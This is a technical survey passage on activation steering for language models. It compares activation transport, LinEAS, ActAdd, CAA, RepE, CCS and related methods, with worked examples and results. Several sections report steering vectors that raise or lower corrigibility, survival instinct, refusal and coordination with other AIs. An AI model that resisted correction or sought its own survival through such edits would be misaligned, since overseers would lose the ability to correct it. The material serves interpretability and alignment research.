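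A larger problem is that AcT also moves activations from harmless text. The harmless values 2, 3 and 4 all lie within the source range of 2 to 8, so Linear-AcT sends them to 1, 1.5 and 2. This moves a harmless sentence from the middle of the target distribution towards its edge or beyond it, because the argument about staying in range applies only to source text. Gemma2-2B rarely wrote anything toxic without steering, so most of the text that AcT steers needed no correction.

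### A strength between 0 and 1

To steer partway, AcT mixes the old activation with the new one:

*T*(*a*, λ) = (1 − λ)*a* + λ*T*(*a*)

A strength of 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and a strength of 1 moves it all the way to its target. In the worked example, 8 moves to 6 at strength 0.5 and to 4 at strength 1. The strength in ITI and CAA has no natural upper limit, but Rodríguez and colleagues argue that users of AcT can simply choose 1.

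They tested this by steering Gemma2-2B to write about seven concepts, including football, clouds and churches. For each concept, they collected 700 sentences that contained it and 700 about other concepts, then steered from the general set towards the specific one. They used Llama3-8B-instruct to judge whether the concept appeared in the output. Linear-AcT did best at a strength of about 1, where the concept appeared in a median of 87% of sentences across concepts. Above 1, the concept became less common and the text quickly became less natural. ITI-C did about as well, but at a strength of about 5.

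A strength of 1 was also best for Linear-AcT in the main toxicity and truthfulness tests, which is good evidence that its scale carries over between tasks. Mean-AcT uses the same 0-to-1 scale but did best at about 2.5 when adding concepts, so using that scale doesn't guarantee that 1 will be the best strength.

Rodríguez and colleagues describe Linear-AcT as needing no tuning, which slightly overstates the case. AcT removes the search for a steering strength, but they still had to choose which layers to steer, and they report the best type of layer for each method. For toxicity, this was a set of normalisation layers in Gemma2-2B and the attention layers in Llama3-8B. For truthfulness, it was all the normalisation layers in both models.

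### Other steering methods as special cases

Rodríguez and colleagues also show that most earlier steering methods fit the same formula, ω*a* + β. Activation addition (ActAdd), which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes β from the difference between two prompts, one positive and one negative. Representation engineering (RepE), by Zou and colleagues, computes a new difference for each input from a pair of prompts. AurA, by Suau and colleagues, only scales down the activations that best distinguish toxic text. Det-zero, an earlier method from Suau's group, replaces selected activations with the target average.

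| Method | Multiplier ω | Added term β |
|---|---|---|
| ActAdd | 1 | Difference between two prompts |
| RepE | 1 | Difference between two prompts, recomputed for each input |
| CAA | 1 | Difference of means |
| ITI-M | 1 | Difference of means |
| ITI-C | 1 | Taken from a classifier's weights |
| AurA | Between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Det-zero | 0 | Target average |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | Difference of means |
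| Linear-AcT | Fitted to sorted values | Fitted to sorted values |

AurA's multiplier depends on how well an activation separates the two sets by itself, as measured by AUROC. AurA leaves an activation unchanged at an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, halves it at 0.75 and sets it to zero at 1. Linear-AcT also rescales activations, but it can shrink or stretch them around any value, while AurA only shrinks them towards zero.

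The CAA and ITI-M rows are the most informative about paired data. Both methods add a difference of means, but only CAA uses matched pairs. The difference is the same however the sentences are matched, so pairing can change CAA's vector only by affecting which sentences are chosen.

The formula leaves out which tokens and layers a method uses, so two methods with identical rows, such as ITI-M and Mean-AcT, can behave very differently. Every method in the table edits each activation separately. Methods that mix activations, for example by rotating them or projecting them into a smaller space, don't fit the formula.

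### LinEAS: training all the layers together

Linear-AcT fits the maps in layer 5 without accounting for their effect on layer 20. The maps in later layers may correct any resulting problem, but the method never revises the maps in layer 5. Rodríguez and colleagues suspect that this is why such maps generalise poorly to new text. Their second method, LinEAS, keeps the same kind of map, with one multiplier and one added term per activation, but trains the maps in all layers together.

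LinEAS needs a score for how far the steered source activations are from the target ones. For one activation, the score is the squared Wasserstein distance, which is the average squared gap between values of the same rank. In the worked example, the gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the distance is (1 + 4 + 9 + 16)/4 = 7.5. Mean-AcT reduces it to 1.25 and Linear-AcT reduces it to 0. The full loss adds these distances over every activation *k* in every steered layer ℓ:

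Loss = Σ_ℓ Σ_k (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*u*₍ᵢ₎ − *v*₍ᵢ₎)²

Here *u*₍ᵢ₎ and *v*₍ᵢ₎ are the *i*-th smallest values of that activation among *n* steered source sentences and *n* unsteered target sentences, respectively. Linear-AcT minimises the same quantity for a single activation, but in LinEAS the source activations in each layer depend on the maps in all earlier layers.

Each training step works as follows:

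1. Take the target activations, which the unmodified model has computed in advance.
2. Run the source sentences through the model with all the current maps switched on.
3. In each steered layer, sort the values of every activation across sentences, compare them with the sorted target values, and add up the loss.
4. Use backpropagation to work out how a small change in each multiplier and added term would affect the total loss.
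5. Adjust them all slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving the model's own weights alone.

For toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 steps with 32 source and 32 target sentences. This is much slower than fitting Linear-AcT, which has a direct formula, but it lets LinEAS change a map in an early layer in response to a mismatch in a much later layer. The code released with *LinEAS* comes with a recommendation to use at least four examples per batch where possible, which makes sense because two or three sorted values represent a distribution poorly.

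In step 3, the first version of the paper mistakenly describes sorting the different activations within a sentence, which would mix up which activation is which. Maiorca's account, based on the final NeurIPS version, describes sorting each activation separately across sentences, as computing the distance requires.

Maiorca also contrasts activation transport with ReFT, which trains small edits to a model's internal vectors and, he says, needs a counterpart for each source example. He accepts that counterparts matter for a task like translation, where the output has to correspond to a particular input, but argues that they often don't exist for toxicity and many other uses. This is probably the best practical reason for using distributions.

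One of the loss's two weaknesses is that it adds raw squared distances, which gives activations with large values more weight. In the activation transport paper's plots for Gemma2-2B, one activation runs from about −10 to 50 and another from about −2 to 1.5. A mismatch of 10% of the range would add hundreds of times more to the loss for the first activation than for the second. Linear-AcT doesn't have this problem because it fits each activation separately.

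The other weakness is that LinEAS never passes the target sentences through its maps during training. The loss therefore doesn't directly penalise changes to harmless text, although the maps will apply to that text when the model is in use. An extra term could penalise any difference between harmless activations before and after steering. LinEAS offers only indirect protection, through an optional penalty that keeps the edits few and small.

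### Steering fewer activations

The penalty pulls every multiplier towards 1 and every added term towards 0, the values at which a map does nothing. It has two parts, and its overall weight is γ:

- An individual part, Σ_ℓ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₁ + ‖*b*_ℓ‖₁), adds up the sizes of all the changes. It tends to switch off single activations.
- A group part, Σ_ℓ √*d*_ℓ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₂ + ‖*b*_ℓ‖₂), measures the overall size of the changes in each layer, where *d*_ℓ is the number of activations in the layer and *b*_ℓ holds its added terms. It tends to switch off whole layers.

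Statisticians call this combination the sparse group lasso. After each ordinary training step, LinEAS subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero. If that amount is 0.05, an added term of 0.20 becomes 0.15 and one of 0.03 becomes zero. LinEAS then shrinks each layer's changes together, and removes all of a layer's changes if their combined size is too small. Maiorca reports that adjusting γ alone, with equal weights on the two parts, gives a useful range of compromises between steering and general performance.

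Rodríguez and colleagues tested the penalty on Qwen-7B with 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. LinEAS could remove as much toxicity by editing about 1% of the activations as by editing nearly all of them. Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU accuracy both improved as LinEAS edited fewer activations. These results fit the earlier explanation of why models tolerate ITI's large shifts. They also suggest that many of the differences between a small toxic set and a small harmless set are incidental, and that a steering method can ignore them.

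The length of training mattered too. With 100 steps, LinEAS removed little toxicity, and with 10,000 it gradually damaged the model, which Rodríguez and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A few dozen sentences are enough to learn a useful map, but a long training run can also fit their incidental details. The main toxicity comparison uses no penalty, so its results don't depend on this selection.

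With a strong group penalty, LinEAS repeatedly selected the same few layers when training maps for five different concepts. Some layers may be better places to steer. If so, users could find them once and reuse them, which would also help with the layer search that Linear-AcT still requires.

### Combining two concepts

A user may want two changes at once, such as a story about both an elephant and football. Training a map for every combination would quickly become impractical, so Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether maps trained separately would work together. They had Gemma2-27B write 50 sentences about each of five concepts (day, night, elephants, football and fishing) and 50 about general situations. They then trained one set of maps per concept for the smaller Gemma2-2B, using both Linear-AcT and LinEAS.

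To combine two concepts, they applied the first map to each activation and the second map to the result, so the order can change the outcome. If one map doubles an activation and the other adds 3, an activation of 1 becomes 5 when doubling comes first and 8 when adding comes first. Gemma2-2B generated 200 continuations of "Once upon a time" for each combination, and Qwen-7B-Instruct judged which concepts were present.

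| What the judge found | Linear-AcT | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|
| The concept, with one map | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| One of the two concepts, with two maps | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Both concepts, with two maps | 0.013 | 0.19 |

The first row is for LinEAS without a penalty, and the last is for its best setting, with both parts of the penalty. Linear-AcT was better at adding one concept but almost useless for adding two. If the two maps had worked independently, and each as well as it did alone, both concepts would have appeared about 67% of the time with Linear-AcT and 53% with LinEAS. Both methods fell far short of that, although some of the shortfall is unavoidable, since a short passage can't easily be set both in the day and at night.

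One likely cause is that each second map was trained on ordinary activations but received ones that the first map had already moved. Two maps that each halve the spread of an activation together cut it to a quarter, which may match neither concept. LinEAS has the same problem, but its joint training seems to make the maps much less fragile. LinEAS reached 0.16 without any penalty, so most of the gain came from that training. Editing fewer activations added only 0.03, perhaps because two sparse sets of maps interfere less often.

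These results come from the first version of *LinEAS*, from March 2025. Its abstract presents composition as one of the main findings, but the abstract of the NeurIPS version doesn't mention it. A success rate of 19% is a large improvement on 1.3%, but still too low for most practical uses.

It also does barely better than prompting. When Rodríguez and colleagues told Gemma2-2B in the prompt to include both concepts, the model did so 17% of the time. A larger model would presumably follow that instruction far more often, so the two results are probably close largely because the model is small.

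## The case for matched pairs

Activation transport and LinEAS compare two sets of sentences, so an accidental difference between the sets can end up in the edit. Supporters of matched pairs try to prevent this by writing two inputs that differ only in the trait being steered. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, argue that if two prompts differ only in the answer to a question, subtracting their activations isolates the behaviour and cancels "other confounding variables".

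### What subtraction cancels

Suppose that removing toxicity from a sentence adds (−2, 1) to a two-number activation, and that the sentence's topic contributes (6, 1) for parking or (0, 3) for ferries. A toxic sentence about parking has the activation (6, 1), and its harmless counterpart has (4, 2). The difference is (−2, 1), exactly the effect of removing toxicity. If we instead compare the toxic parking sentence with a harmless one about ferries, which has the activation (−2, 4), the difference is (−8, 3), and most of it comes from the change of topic.

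A matched pair doesn't depend on large, balanced sets to cancel the topic, so in principle one pair is enough.

This assumes that topic and trait make separate contributions that add up. If a model represents rudeness one way in a complaint and another way in a joke, the difference will vary from pair to pair, and no single vector will be right for all of them.

### ActAdd: a single pair

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, took the argument almost literally. Their method, ActAdd, needs two short prompts:

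1. Write a prompt for each side of the contrast, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run both through the model and record the residual stream at one layer.
3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, token by token, and multiply the result by a chosen strength.
4. Run the user's prompt, add the result to the activations at the start of it, and let the model continue.

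GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, completed "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When Turner and colleagues replaced "Hate" with a blank, the model still insulted the reader. This suggests that the counterpart matters, although it is only one example. However, a blank worked well as the counterpart for a topic. The "weddings" minus blank vector put wedding-related words in over 90% of completions at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering.

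The love–hate pair also worked on a larger scale. When Turner and colleagues used it to steer LLaMA-3-8B's continuations of negative film reviews, the share of positive continuations rose from 41.7% to 66.9%. But the text became much less natural, with its perplexity under a separate model rising from 6.1 to 15.2.

A vector computed from a single pair reflects every peculiarity of the two prompts. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in the phrases and contexts where they appear. Turner and colleagues tried several pairs before settling on the ones they present, so anyone steering toward a new trait will probably need some trial and error.

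### CAA: the average over many pairs

Panickssery and colleagues designed CAA to reduce this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. They used multiple-choice questions, such as one asking whether the model consents to being changed to speak more informally, with "yes" and "no" as options A and B. CAA turns them into a vector as follows:

1. Make two copies of each question. End one with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer.
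2. Run both copies through the model and record the residual stream at the answer letter, in one layer.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first, and average the differences over all the questions.
4. While the model writes its reply, add a multiple of this average at every token after the user's prompt.

In symbols, with *p*ᵢ for a question and *c*ᵢ⁺ and *c*ᵢ⁻ for its two answer letters,

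*v* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*a*(*p*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ⁺) − *a*(*p*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ⁻)]

The two texts differ only in the answer letter, but the activations for "A" and "B" always form separate clusters. Each difference therefore reflects both the change of behaviour and the change of letter. The effect of the letter cancels across pairs only if option A shows the behaviour about as often as option B, so even pairs this closely matched need a balanced dataset.

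Panickssery and colleagues tested whether an answer letter captures a behaviour by letting the model continue after each letter, and found that it typically went on to justify the chosen answer. From about a third of the way through the layers, the activations separated by behaviour as well as by letter.

They built vectors for seven behaviours from 290 to 1,000 questions each and tested them on 50 new questions per behaviour. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer showing corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, was 0.57 without steering. It rose to 0.83 when they added the vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. The sycophancy score, however, fell in both cases, from 0.63 to 0.60 with addition and to 0.56 with subtraction.

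### RepE: the direction in which pairs vary most

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, also subtract activations within pairs but don't average the differences. Their method, RepE, has three steps. For a behaviour such as honesty, they:

1. Take ordinary instructions and responses, and put each one into two prompts, one telling the model to be honest and one telling it to be dishonest.
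2. Record the activations at each token of the response under both prompts.
3. Subtract within each pair, reverse the sign of every second difference, and find the first principal component, which is the direction along which the differences vary most.

The sign reversal is essential because principal component analysis (PCA) normally subtracts the average before it looks for variation. If all the differences pointed the same way, PCA would subtract the direction we want to find. After the reversal, half of them point towards honesty and half away from it, so honesty becomes a major source of variation. The direction PCA finds has no natural sign or length, so the user has to work out which end means "honest" and how strongly to apply it.

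Zou and colleagues report that pairing can improve results when the two inputs are similar except in the target trait, and that 5 to 128 examples are typically enough. The variant mentioned earlier, which computes a new difference for each input, controlled the model much more strongly than a fixed vector did, but it needs extra model runs each time.

### CCS: pairs without truth labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses pairs differently. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) designed it to find out what a model treats as true without telling it any right answers. They answer each yes/no question both ways, so that one of the two statements must be true and the other false, but nobody has to label which is which.

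CCS first subtracts the average "yes" activation from all the "yes" statements, and the average "no" activation from all the "no" statements. Otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the word "yes" or "no". It then trains a linear classifier that gives each statement a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "yes" and *p*⁻ for "no", by minimising the average over all pairs of

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

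The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which penalizes answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

CCS can't work without its pairs, because the loss compares the two answers to the same question. RepE's principal component also depends on how the examples are paired.

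Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Burns and colleagues got 67.2% by asking the models directly and adjusting for their bias towards one answer, and 83.7% with a classifier trained on labels. CCS doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true", so they scored it both ways and kept the better result, which makes slight use of labels.

CCS was designed to read activations, but Li and colleagues used its direction for steering, where it helped less than either version of ITI. The direction may also have little to do with truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that removing the yes/no difference leaves the next most prominent feature, which needn't be the model's knowledge. If half the statements also mentioned someone's opinion, for instance, CCS might learn to detect agreement with that opinion.

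### When every pair differs by the same vector

CAA, RepE and ITI can give different vectors from the same pairs. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared them by starting from an ideal case in which each positive activation equals its negative partner plus one constant vector *v*\*:

*h*⁺ᵢ = *h*⁻ᵢ + *v*\*

Take three negative activations at (−10, 0), (0, 0) and (10, 0), with positive partners at (−10, 1), (0, 1) and (10, 1). The first number might represent topic. Here *v*\* is (0, 1), and the methods do very different things with it:

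- The mean of differences is (0, 1), so CAA recovers *v*\* exactly.
- PCA on the six activations gives (1, 0), the topic direction, because that is where most of the variation is.
- PCA on the three differences gives nothing, because they are identical and have no variation.
- A classifier finds the right direction here, but ITI then sets the vector's length to the standard deviation along that direction, which is 0.5. The result is half as long as it should be.

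When the data is less symmetrical, the classifier's direction can be wrong too. Im and Li show that the classifier's first training step points close to *v*\*, but later steps can move its direction away from *v*\*, especially with few examples.

They also prove a more general result that doesn't need a constant difference. The vector *v* that brings negative activations closest to their positive counterparts, measured by the average of ‖*h*⁺ − *h*⁻ − *v*‖², is the mean of differences, E[*h*⁺ − *h*⁻], because an average minimises squared error. CAA therefore has the best fixed vector for moving activations by this measure, but the result doesn't show that a shorter distance between activations means better behaviour. It also doesn't show that pairs are necessary, since the mean of differences equals the difference of means, which can be computed from unpaired data.

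The criticism of PCA doesn't quite apply to RepE as Zou and colleagues describe it, because Im and Li's formula leaves out the sign reversal. With the reversal, the three differences in the example become (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 1), and their first principal component is the right direction.

### How real pairs depart from the ideal

CAA's own pairs can't satisfy the ideal case if the behaviour is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, because the change of letter points one way in some pairs and the opposite way in others. Averaging the differences removes the letter's effect, but PCA treats it as a large source of variation. This could explain why Im and Li found that positive and negative activations for corrigibility differed in a direction almost perpendicular to the PCA vector. Reversing the sign of every second difference wouldn't solve the problem if the letter affected the activations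 more than the behaviour did.

Im and Li tested the methods on Llama 2-7B-Chat with CAA-style questions about seven behaviours, including one-boxing, a choice in the decision-theory puzzle known as Newcomb's problem. The figures are the percentages of new questions on which the steered model preferred the target answer.

| Behaviour | CAA | PCA of differences | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 52 |
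| Corrigibility | 90 | 68 | 82 |
| One-boxing | 64 | 48 | 50 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 80 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 44 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 54 |

CAA performed best on every behaviour, in both steering directions. The test probably favours it somewhat. Im and Li chose the layer based on how well the mean of differences worked there, and they tried strengths only up to 3, although they had noticed that the classifier's vectors were much shorter. When the model wrote its own answers, the classifier performed best on three of the seven behaviours. On corrigibility, adding rather than subtracting the classifier's vector changed GPT-4's rating by 7.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.3 for CAA.

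The difference of means also beat classifier weights in Li and colleagues' 2023 experiments, so this part of the result seems fairly solid, at least for multiple-choice answers. But all the methods in Im and Li's test learned from the same pairs, so the test supports averaging but didn't measure how well it would work with unpaired data.

### Methods that need preferred or desired outputs

A matched pair shows how activations differ when a trait is present, but CAA does not test whether adding that difference changes the model's output. Some methods train the edit directly on that output, which requires stronger supervision.

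BiPO, short for bi-directional preference optimisation, is a method that Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It learns from prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. As Im and Li summarise it, training adjusts the steering vector to increase the ratio

*P*(preferred response) / *P*(rejected response)

where both probabilities come from the steered model. A direction that separates the responses but has no effect on the output wouldn't help, so training has no reason to choose it. On the other hand, if the preferred responses are usually longer, a vector that makes the model write more will also improve the ratio.

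Representation finetuning (ReFT), introduced by Wu and colleagues, also in 2024, requires the desired output for each input. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains small functions that edit the activations to make that output more likely. The edit can depend on the activation, so ReFT can learn changes that adding a constant vector could not make. However, someone has to supply the outputs, and for an open-ended trait such as politeness, many outputs are acceptable.

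### Training on pairs instead of averaging them

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) is an attempt to get the benefits of training without using preferred outputs. The method uses 800 synthetic pairs, each made by inserting "honest" into one copy of a template and "dishonest" into the other. Each text stops before the model starts to answer. Clark estimates that about 95% of the activation at that point is common to both versions, and the rest must contain whatever would make the two answers differ.

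AntiPaSTO then trains small rotations of the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, with an adjustable coefficient that controls the edit. At +1, the edit should widen the gap between the honest and dishonest activations, and at −1 it should do the opposite. Two constraints keep the edit usable. One limits how far the next-token probabilities can move, more tightly where the model was already confident. The other requires the model's preferences to change in opposite directions at the two settings. This method is closer to fine-tuning than vector addition is, but a user can still adjust the edit's strength or switch it off.

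Clark tested AntiPaSTO on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values. The score measured how well the two settings flipped the model's choices in opposite directions. On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 6.9 times as high as telling the model to be honest or dishonest. On the larger Gemma-3-12B it scored 2.5 times as high, but only after Clark did some searching for a good training run. Results typically varied by 5 to 7 points between runs with different random starting values, and Clark used only three runs.

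In the same tests, steering with simple arithmetic on activations failed completely. Matched pairs alone weren't enough, and most of AntiPaSTO's advantage probably comes from training.

Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, improve on CAA's average in another way. Their edit pulls each activation towards nearby target examples and pushes it away from nearby source examples. For an activation *x*, with target activations *b*ⱼ and source activations *a*ᵢ, the direction of the push is

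*g* = averageⱼ[*k*(*x*, *b*ⱼ)(*b*ⱼ − *x*)] − averageᵢ[*k*(*x*, *a*ᵢ)(*a*ᵢ − *x*)]

The weight *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²) shrinks towards zero as *y* gets further from *x*. If source activations cluster around 0 and target activations around −4 and 4, the difference of means is zero and CAA does nothing. Kernelized steering would move an activation of 1 towards 4 and an activation of −1 towards −4.

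Abdullaev and colleagues report that their method had the strongest effect of any they tested on four CAA behaviours. This count excludes behaviours on which steering had no effect. The CAA data comes in pairs, but their formula treats the positive and negative examples as two unpaired sets, as activation transport does.

### When paired vectors fail or backfire

CAA did not always work, even in Panickssery and colleagues' own tests. When Llama 2 7B Chat wrote free-form answers, the refusal score was 4.6 out of 10 whether they added the vector, subtracted it or left the model alone. According to Braun, Tan and colleagues later found that vectors that work on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others, and that some behaviours can't be steered at all. Changing the style of the prompt can also weaken a vector.

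One cause is that CAA, like ITI, adds the same amount whatever the current activation is. If a negative activation is at 0 and its positive partner is at 1, the best vector adds 1. This moves the negative example to 1, as intended, but moves an already positive example to 2, where the model may not behave usefully. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the same criticism of CAA.

Im and Li measured the damage only on questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer. CAA lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 percentage points for one-boxing, 44 for corrigibility and 53 for survival instinct. The classifier's vectors raised it by 1 to 12 points. CAA still had the best overall scores because it gained so much on the other questions. Activation transport has a similar problem with text that was already harmless, so this weakness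 isn't specific to paired data.

Vectors can also change behaviours that nobody meant to steer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours in three open models. Only 52, 52 and 47 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. In 33% to 50% of the combinations they tested, steering one behaviour significantly changed another. Much of this followed a single pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse. The vectors came from prompts that express or suppress a behaviour, which needn't be close counterparts. Vectors built from more closely matched pairs might therefore have fewer side effects, but Ong and colleagues didn't test that.

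Braun used CAA on 36 datasets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and found that two properties of the training activations predicted how reliably a steering vector would work.

The first is how well the pairs agree, measured by the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. If every difference is (−2, 1), all the cosines are 1. If half the differences are (3, 1) and half are (−3, 1), the average is (0, 1), but each difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with it, so the vector describes a change that hardly any pair shows.

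The second is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction. A large gap between the averages helps little if both groups are so spread out that they overlap. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Users can calculate both measures before steering, which gives them an early warning for little effort. Measuring separation takes only two labelled sets, but agreement has to be measured on real pairs, because differences between randomly matched sentences would also vary with topic and length. Being able to measure agreement is a practical advantage of matched pairs, even if the vector turns out much the same without them.

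Wording the training prompts more carefully may not help when a behaviour is hard to steer. Braun wrote the prompts in seven ways and got vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions for the same behaviour. The vectors performed about equally well overall, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

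## Does pairing change the estimated direction?

Reshuffling the pairs in CAA's training data would not change its steering vector, because the average difference depends only on which sentences are in each set. Matched pairs can still produce a better vector, because writing them changes which sentences are in the sets. The resulting estimate is less noisy and usually excludes differences in topic and other accidental differences. More unpaired data can reduce the noise, but it can't remove the accidental differences.

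### Why shuffling leaves the average alone

Write *a*ᵢ for the source activations and *b*ᵢ for their target partners, with *n* of each. Then

(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *b*ᵢ − (1/*n*) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ

The left side is CAA's mean of pair differences. The right side is the difference of means, which doesn't depend on which *b* is paired with which *a*.

For example, the toxic sentences from the last section are at (6, 1) for parking and (0, 3) for ferries, and their harmless counterparts are at (4, 2) and (−2, 4).

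| Partners | Differences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | (−2, 1) and (−2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Swapped | (−8, 3) and (4, −1) | (−2, 1) |

Shuffling the pairs makes each difference mostly about topic, but these topic differences cancel when averaged, so the mean vector stays the same. Braun notes that the vector is "insensitive to how activations are paired". Im and Li's proof that the mean of differences is the best fixed vector also holds for any pairing. Shuffling increases the error that remains after steering, but the same vector still minimises it.

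The two averages are equal only if every example has the same weight, as *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) states. Suppose one question has one true and three false answers, and another has three true and one false. If we pool the answers, the first question supplies a quarter of the true set and three quarters of the false set, so the difference of means includes half the difference between the two topics. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) avoids this by computing a contrast within each question and then averaging over questions. This requires knowing which answers share a question, but it does not require pairing individual true and false answers.

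Response length can also affect the weights. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* averages over all the tokens in a set, so a 200-token response counts ten times as much as a 20-token one.

### Methods that shuffling would break

ITI-C trains its classifiers on individually labelled activations, and activation transport sorts the values before matching them, so neither method depends on how the data are paired, unlike RepE and contrast-consistent search (CCS).

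In the last section's ideal example, three source sentences have topic values of −10, 0 and 10. With the right partners, every difference is (0, 1), and RepE recovers that direction. If we instead give each source sentence its neighbour's partner, the differences become (10, 1), (10, 1) and (−20, 1). CAA's average is still (0, 1), but after the sign reversal the differences vary almost entirely along the first activation, so PCA returns the topic direction.

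*EasySteer* (2025), a software toolkit for steering, includes two kinds of PCA that depend on pairs in this way. One works on the differences within pairs. The other subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, leaving two opposite vectors. EasySteer then chooses the sign of the resulting direction by checking which set has the higher average along it, a step that requires only set labels.

CCS would fail more completely. Its loss relies on exactly one statement in each pair being true, but "yes" to one question and "no" to another can both be true. If we matched statements at random and half were true, a perfect truth detector would have an average loss of 0.75. A classifier that always answered 0.5 would have a loss of 0.25, so training would favour it over the truth detector.

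### Pairs make the estimate less noisy

For the difference of means, the benefit of pairs begins with sampling noise. Take a single activation with standard deviation *s*₁ across source sentences and *s*₂ across target sentences. Let *r* be the correlation between partners, which is high when a sentence and its counterpart share most of their content. The difference within one pair has variance *s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂, and averaging over *n* independent pairs divides that by *n*:

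With *n* pairs: (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂)/*n*

With *n* + *n* unpaired examples: (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/*n*

Pairing lowers the variance by twice the covariance divided by *n*. This is a general statistical result, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) proves it for human evaluation scores. If both standard deviations are 1 and *r* is 0.9, the variance is 0.2/*n* with pairs and 2/*n* without. Thirty-two pairs are then as precise as 320 source and 320 target sentences collected separately. The standard error with pairs is √0.1, or about 0.32, times the standard error without them. The formula in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a paper on economic simulations, gives the same ratio.

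The amount of data that pairing saves depends heavily on *r*. When *r* is 0.3, which might be realistic for loosely matched free-form text, 32 pairs are equivalent to only about 46 + 46 unpaired examples.

Noise matters more for a whole vector than for a single activation, because every activation adds its own error. Imagine a layer with 4,096 activations, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a true difference of 0.1 between the sets. The squared length of the true vector is 4,096 × 0.01, or about 41. With 32 + 32 unpaired sentences, the squared length of the error is about 4,096 × 2/32 = 256. If the errors are independent, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is roughly

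√(41/(41 + 256)) = 0.37

With 32 pairs and *r* = 0.9, it is 0.78. Unpaired data reaches the same figure with 320 + 320 sentences, and 0.97 with 3,200 + 3,200. These numbers are only illustrative, because real activations are correlated and real differences are unevenly spread. Still, they show how a small unpaired set could yield a direction that is mostly noise.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives indirect evidence of how high *r* is in practice. It compares training data made of insecure code with an "educational" twin, and measures both against the same test prompts. The effect size, which is the difference divided by its standard deviation, was 0.50 with pairing and 0.08 without. If the two conditions vary equally and both figures use the usual definitions, the correlation *r* must be about 0.99. The measure is based on gradients rather than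 steering vectors, so it shows only that very high correlations can occur in language models.

Pairing can also add noise. In CAA's multiple-choice data, each pair contains one "A" and one "B", so any activation that tracks only the letter is perfectly negatively correlated between partners. If that activation is 1 for "A" and −1 for "B", each difference is 2 or −2. With 100 pairs and randomly assigned letters, the letter effect left in the average difference has a standard deviation of 0.2. It would be 0.14 for independent texts with random letters. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomise which letter shows the behaviour. Having "A" show the behaviour in exactly half the pairs would remove the effect.

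### More data does not remove a confound

Suppose 70% of the toxic sentences are political, but only 20% of the harmless ones are. Let *t* be the change in activation that comes from removing toxicity, *p* the average difference between political and non-political text, and *m* the average for toxic text that isn't political. If the two effects add up, then

Average toxic activation = *m* + 0.7*p*

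Average harmless activation = *m* + *t* + 0.2*p*

Difference of means = *t* − 0.5*p*

The vector removes toxicity, but it also subtracts half the politics direction. A model steered at full strength would be less likely to discuss politics, even politely.

Collecting more sentences from the same sources doesn't help, because the estimate converges to *t* − 0.5*p*. For an activation that political content raises by one standard deviation, 320 + 320 sentences give sampling noise of about 0.08 standard deviations and an error from politics of 0.5. With a hundred times as much data, the noise falls to 0.008 but the error from politics stays at 0.5. Even a gap of eight percentage points in political content would cause an error in this activation as large as the noise at 320 + 320.

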